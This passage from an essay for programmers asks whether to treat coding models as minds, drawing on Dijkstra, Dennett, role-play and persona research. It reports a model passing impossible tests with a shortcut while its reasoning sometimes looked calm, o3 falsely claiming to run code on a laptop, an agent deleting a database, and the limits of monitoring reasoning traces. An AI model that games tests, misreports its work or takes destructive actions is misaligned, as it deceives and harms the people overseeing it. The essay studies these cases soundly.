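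But the idea draws attention to tone and talkativeness, which people notice anyway. Saved preferences can also strengthen the impression that nothing has changed, so a programmer who turns on memory should prune them along with the instruction file. A side-by-side comparison should include a job with a missing file, because a friendly, familiar report doesn't help if it fails to mention that the file is missing.

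## Is it ever right to reason about a coding model as if it had a mind?

Anthropic suggests getting to know a new model version as a new character, which makes sense only if it helps to think of a model as a character. Computer scientists were arguing about this way of thinking decades before language models existed. The practical dispute is over whether asking what a program wants or believes helps people predict it or stops them from understanding it. A programmer can take a side without deciding whether machines can be conscious.

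### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who spent much of his career on how to write correct programs, thought anthropomorphism did great harm. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he called it the worst of computing's misleading analogies. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he suggested fining people who used it a quarter if they were undergraduates and five dollars if they were faculty.

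Dijkstra's main argument is that because people act one step at a time, a programmer who pictures a program as a person will try to understand it by following what it does on one input after another. A program can run in far more ways than anyone could follow, so Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove from its text that every possible run is correct.

He illustrated this with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8-by-8 board. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but colouring the board like a chessboard makes it possible to prove the answer without examining any of them. Each domino covers one white and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works.

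Nobody has an equivalent of the chessboard colouring for a coding model. The closest thing the model has to a program text is its weights, and no one can prove from them that it will fix a login bug. Programmers have to study how it behaves, which is what Dijkstra wanted them to avoid. His objection is much stronger for the code that the model writes. A programmer can determine from a function whether it handles time zones correctly, and that matters more than whether the agent "understood" them.

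Dijkstra also warned that people expect machines to behave smoothly, as most physical tools do. If a hammer works on the smallest nail and the largest, it will work on the sizes in between. But changing a single bit in a program can change everything it does. Coding models are somewhat like programs in this respect. A harmless rewording can produce different code, and an agent that manages an easy task and a hard one may fail at something in between, which a junior engineer is less likely to do.

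He even objected to the word "bug", which suggests that something crept into the program while the programmer wasn't looking, and preferred "error" because the programmer made it. Wiles has much the same worry about people who blame a spreadsheet called Steve.

In *Dijkstra Was Wrong About 'Radical Novelty'*, Guzdial replies that a growing body of research examines how people learn computing through metaphor. This is a fair point about teaching, but it doesn't show that a metaphor will still lead to good predictions once the student knows the subject.

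### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of treating some machines as if they had minds. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics. With the design stance, they rely on what its makers built it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because they set it for seven. With the intentional stance, they assume it has beliefs and goals and predict that it will do what is rational given them.

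Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the electronics and probably doesn't know the program, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett thought this assumption was justified because it predicts well, and better than anything else the opponent could use. The same argument doesn't justify saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, because that adds nothing to knowing that it's heavy.

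It makes more sense to reason about a coding agent as if it had a mind than to reason about a lectern that way. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to make a failing test pass, but the faulty function isn't in the file where the programmer expected it. Someone who assumes that the agent "wants" the test to pass and "doesn't know" where the function is will predict that it searches the project. They will usually be right, even if they know nothing about tokens.

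The intentional stance relies on the machine behaving more or less rationally. When it doesn't, Dennett advised switching to the design stance. If an agent ignores an instruction from two hours ago, it's better to ask whether the instruction is still in the context. Asking what the agent was trying to achieve is probably a waste of time.

To test Dennett's standard directly, researchers could ask programmers to predict an agent's next action. They would describe the agent's apparent goals to one group and its context and tools to another, then compare how often each group was right. The evidence so far is less direct.

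### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of the beliefs and goals that a programmer attributes to a coding assistant as belonging to a character. If the context describes a helpful assistant talking to a user, the model is likely to continue with what such an assistant would say, so it in effect plays that part. A programmer can say that the assistant "thinks" the fault is in the parser without crediting the model with thoughts of its own, much as a reader can say that Hamlet suspects his uncle.

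This middle position keeps the everyday words but limits what they commit anyone to. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says it lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

It also makes different predictions than one would make about a person. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. A person would choose one, say a piano, and stick to it, but the chatbot can play without choosing anything. It can keep its answers consistent and then name an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

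A programmer can test an agent's stated reasons by regenerating its explanation. If the agent chose one date library over another, and it cites speed the first time and licensing the second, it probably hadn't settled on either reason beforehand. Getting the same reason each time would be weaker evidence that it had, since a false reason can also be the most probable one.

Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by writing the object down in text hidden from the user. A coding agent can similarly write down its plan. Once "use the new login module" is in a file that the agent has read, it can influence every later step. Asking for a written plan before the work starts is therefore more useful than asking afterwards what the plan was.

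The role-play view can explain some confident errors without supposing that the model is lying. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that can't look anything up and whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion because that's what a knowledgeable person would have said in 2018. An agent that calls a function removed from the latest release of a library may be making the same kind of mistake, and the fix is to give it the current documentation.

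Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before the later training that turns them into products, so their picture of a model with many characters in play may fit a commercial assistant less well. They also concede that the difference between playing a part and really acting matters less once the model can use tools. For example, an agent playing the part of someone deleting a database would really delete it if it had the password.

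### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to finished assistants such as Claude, and credit Shanahan and colleagues, among others, with earlier versions of it. To predict text by and about people, a model has to learn the behavior of many different characters. Later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story.

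Some of the most persuasive evidence for the persona selection model involves code. When researchers trained a language model to give insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The persona selection model predicts that training will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would write the training examples, and a person who secretly put security holes in other people's code would probably be malicious in other ways too.

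Researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the model no longer became broadly harmful. Again, this is what one would expect of a person, because someone who writes insecure code on request, perhaps for a security course, isn't being malicious. The result is much harder to predict by assuming that the model simply learned a pattern of bad code.

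The account also helps explain some odd false reports. Answers from OpenAI's o3 model sometimes included the claim that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. No such laptop existed, but the model was trained on text by people who run code on their laptops and write about doing so.

Models also make mistakes that few people would. Some have given 9.11 as larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that it does, answered "No", and then corrected its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the underlying model, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does.

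That may be right, but it makes the account difficult to refute. If humanlike behaviour is evidence for the character and strange behaviour is only a poor portrayal of it, little could count as evidence against the account. It also limits the account's usefulness to programmers, since the account is better at predicting what the Assistant will attempt than whether it will succeed.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the model has no goals and runs the character like an operating system runs a program. They expect that much heavier training after the first stage could make assistants less like characters from human writing, although they didn't notice this happening in 2025. Coding could be one of the first areas where it happens, because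 programs can check the answers automatically, which makes heavy training easy.

All three work at Anthropic, which gives its model a human name and a carefully designed character, so it's unsurprising that they find the character useful to study. The experiments on insecure code don't depend on that, and their results are hard to explain without something like a character.

### Is "thinking" text really thinking?

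*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the "thinking" text many assistants produce improves their answers, but argues that users shouldn't read it as an account of how the model reached its answers. Training usually rewards the model for a correct final answer, regardless of what the text before it contains.

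To test this, the researchers trained models on mazes, the correct routes, and the steps that a standard route-finding algorithm called A* takes to find those routes. A* has exact rules, so they could check whether the steps a model wrote were valid and led to its route. They found that valid steps and correct routes were only loosely connected, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Next, they trained models on steps that belonged to different mazes. The models did about as well as before, and sometimes better, though the mismatch should have ruined the results if the steps worked as reasoning. Models trained on a mixture of matching and mismatched steps did worse than models trained on only one kind. The researchers took this to suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

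The length of the text was misleading too. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote very long traces when the start and finish were in open space with no walls, sometimes until it had filled its context window. A programmer who sees an agent "think" for five minutes about a one-line change shouldn't conclude that the change is difficult.

A model trained on mazes is very different from a commercial coding agent. The experiments show that text can help a model without making sense as reasoning, but they don't show that the text from Claude or Codex makes no sense. Kambhampati and colleagues don't claim this either. They argue that any meaning people find in the text may be accidental, so users shouldn't rely on it. They also report similar results from ordinary language models, which did better when trained on right answers with wrong reasoning than with right reasoning.

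The disagreement matters for safety because some researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by monitoring this text and have asked AI companies to keep it readable. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group as the maze work, calls it unwise to rely on the text for monitoring in safety-critical settings without better evidence that it reflects what the model computes. Kambhampati and colleagues take the request to keep the text readable as a sign that the link between the text and the computation is fragile. Even if it is, the text could still be worth monitoring, as long as nobody treats a harmless-looking trace as proof that nothing is wrong.

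In the experiment most relevant to programmers, people who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's reasoning text, or with a summary of that text. The text and the summaries both made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was correct. Most vendors show summaries, so hiding the full text doesn't remove the problem.

Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. These have to mean something outside the model, because the software acts on them. A test command in the log, followed by its output, is good evidence that the tests ran, and much stronger than a statement in the trace such as "I should run the whole test suite."

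### "Desperate" code

Anthropic has also looked for humanlike states inside the model instead of in its text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the work, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and averaged that activity to find a pattern for each emotion.

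In one test, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first version was correct but too slow. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when Claude considered cheating. All the test lists shared a mathematical property, and Claude used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists in general. The pattern then faded.

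To test whether the pattern helped cause the cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it while Claude worked on similar tasks, and Claude cheated more often. When they strengthened the "calm" pattern, it cheated less.

Claude's text did not reliably show this. When the researchers weakened "calm", Claude's cheating came with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. So expecting the model to act like a desperate person gave the right prediction, but a programmer who checked its "thoughts" could have missed the desperation. Anthropic's findings support both predicting the model's behavior as if it were a person's and Kambhampati's warning.

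Anthropic concludes that some anthropomorphic reasoning is essential for understanding these models, but that the results don't show whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that patterns in the model's activity mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of other characters. They found no lasting mood.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the more modest term "functional emotions". In animals, an emotion changes attention, the speed of decisions and motivation all at once. According to the paper, Claude's patterns influence its output without having this combined effect. If that's correct, "emotion" is a poor name, but strengthening the pattern still makes the model cheat more.

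Users of a hosted model can't adjust these patterns, so it's less clear what a programmer should do with the finding. *Desperation in LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) describes agents that seemed to become desperate when they kept failing and he kept pushing them. This is one person's impression, and he had just read Anthropic's paper. After several failures, it would be sensible to check that the task is possible and tell the agent that it may report failure. Starting a new session may also help. Someone who thinks of the model only as processing text could recommend this too, because it removes a long record of failures from the context.

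### Giving reasons

In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic repeats its advice to give reasons and suggests explaining what the larger task is, who it's for and what the result will enable them to do. A programmer might ask for a list of customers as a spreadsheet file and add that an accountant in Germany will open it to check sales tax. A person who knew that would probably include the tax numbers and use a date format that the accountant's software accepts, and an agent may well do the same.

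Anthropic says that Fable 5 tends to perform better when given the reason for a request, but gives no figures. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the model grasps purposes as a person does, because the reason also contains information. The phrase "an accountant in Germany" makes German date formats a more likely continuation, whether or not the model grasps the purpose. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare a useful reason with one that might motivate a person but contains no information about the task, such as "my boss is already angry with me".

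According to the same guide, Fable 5 occasionally offers to stop or cuts its work short in very long sessions, most often when the harness displays a countdown of the tokens remaining. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or reassuring the model that it has plenty of room left. One might treat an anxious colleague the same way, but the behavior could also reflect a pattern in written text, where passages about running out of space tend to come before passages about wrapping up.

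The table compares what a programmer might predict from thinking about a person with what they might predict from the agent's context and tools.

| Situation | Thinking of a person | Thinking of context and tools | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request explains its purpose | Fills gaps more sensibly | Has more information to work from | Tends to help |
| A countdown shows the space running out | Hurries or wants to stop | Text about limits leads to wrapping up | Occasionally stops early |
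| A correction from last week, with no saved note | Remembers it | Has no record of it | May well repeat the mistake |
| A question about why it made a choice | Usually remembers roughly why | Writes a plausible reason | The reason may be false |
| Repeated failure at an impossible task | May be tempted to cheat | No clear prediction | Cheats more when the "desperate" pattern is stronger |

In the first two rows, both approaches give the right answer, but thinking of the model as a person is quicker. In the next two they disagree, and the programmer who thinks about context and tools is right. The last row is the only one where thinking of a person gives an answer that the other approach doesn't. The experiments on insecure code belong in that row too, but they concern training, which most programmers never do. So person-like reasoning gives a reasonable first guess about what an agent will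 do with a request, but a programmer who knows something specific about the agent's memory or tools should rely on that instead.

### Prediction without belief

A programmer can predict that an agent will cut corners on an impossible task without believing that it suffers. The prediction doesn't make the agent accountable either. If it cheats, the programmer has learned to check the tests more carefully, and whoever merges the code is still responsible for it.

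Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then the system really does have beliefs, in the only sense that matters. Someone can use the stance without accepting this, and someone who accepts it can still deny that the system is conscious.

Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. This is partly because they predict that a model that portrays the Assistant as mistreated may also portray it as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer. Most programmers would not need to follow this recommendation, since such sabotage is mainly a concern for companies that train models.

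The harder problem is that people who start by using a word like "wants" as shorthand may come to mean it literally. At firms that put AI on the organisation chart, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents shifted some responsibility to a system that couldn't be held accountable.

### Holding two pictures at once

Valovy (2025), in *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization*, suggests that developers have to hold two contradictory models of an AI partner at once, one of something like a person and one of a machine. Many programmers would probably recognise this, but it's a theoretical claim. The dissertation's experiments and interviews mainly concern which programming roles suit which personalities, so they provide little evidence on whether developers hold both models, or whether those who do get better results.

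*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) has more direct evidence about how programmers picture a coding assistant. It compared versions of an assistant, all instructed to act as a pair programmer. Participants rated how much each version seemed like a tool, giving an average of 5.67 to the one that only answered requests and 3.61 to one that also offered help unprompted. One participant said the more active assistant asked whether he or it should do a small job. He said he would, but it replied "Great I'll do it" and did the job itself, which he found true to life.

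The study shows that a design change can move people from one picture towards the other, but not that they hold both. An average of 3.61 on a single scale could come from people who see a bit of each, people who aren't sure, or people who disagree with one another. Anthis and colleagues, who studied how people make sense of AI in general, found that people tend to default to particular ways of seeing it, which makes more nuanced positions hard to promote. This gives some reason to doubt that people hold both pictures.

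"Contradictory" is probably too strong a word. A reader can predict what Hamlet will do from his character and also know that he'll do nothing after the last page. These answer different questions, and the hard part for a programmer is noticing which one they're asking. For example, whether Jason Lemkin's deleted database could be recovered depended on Replit's software, not on the agent's character.
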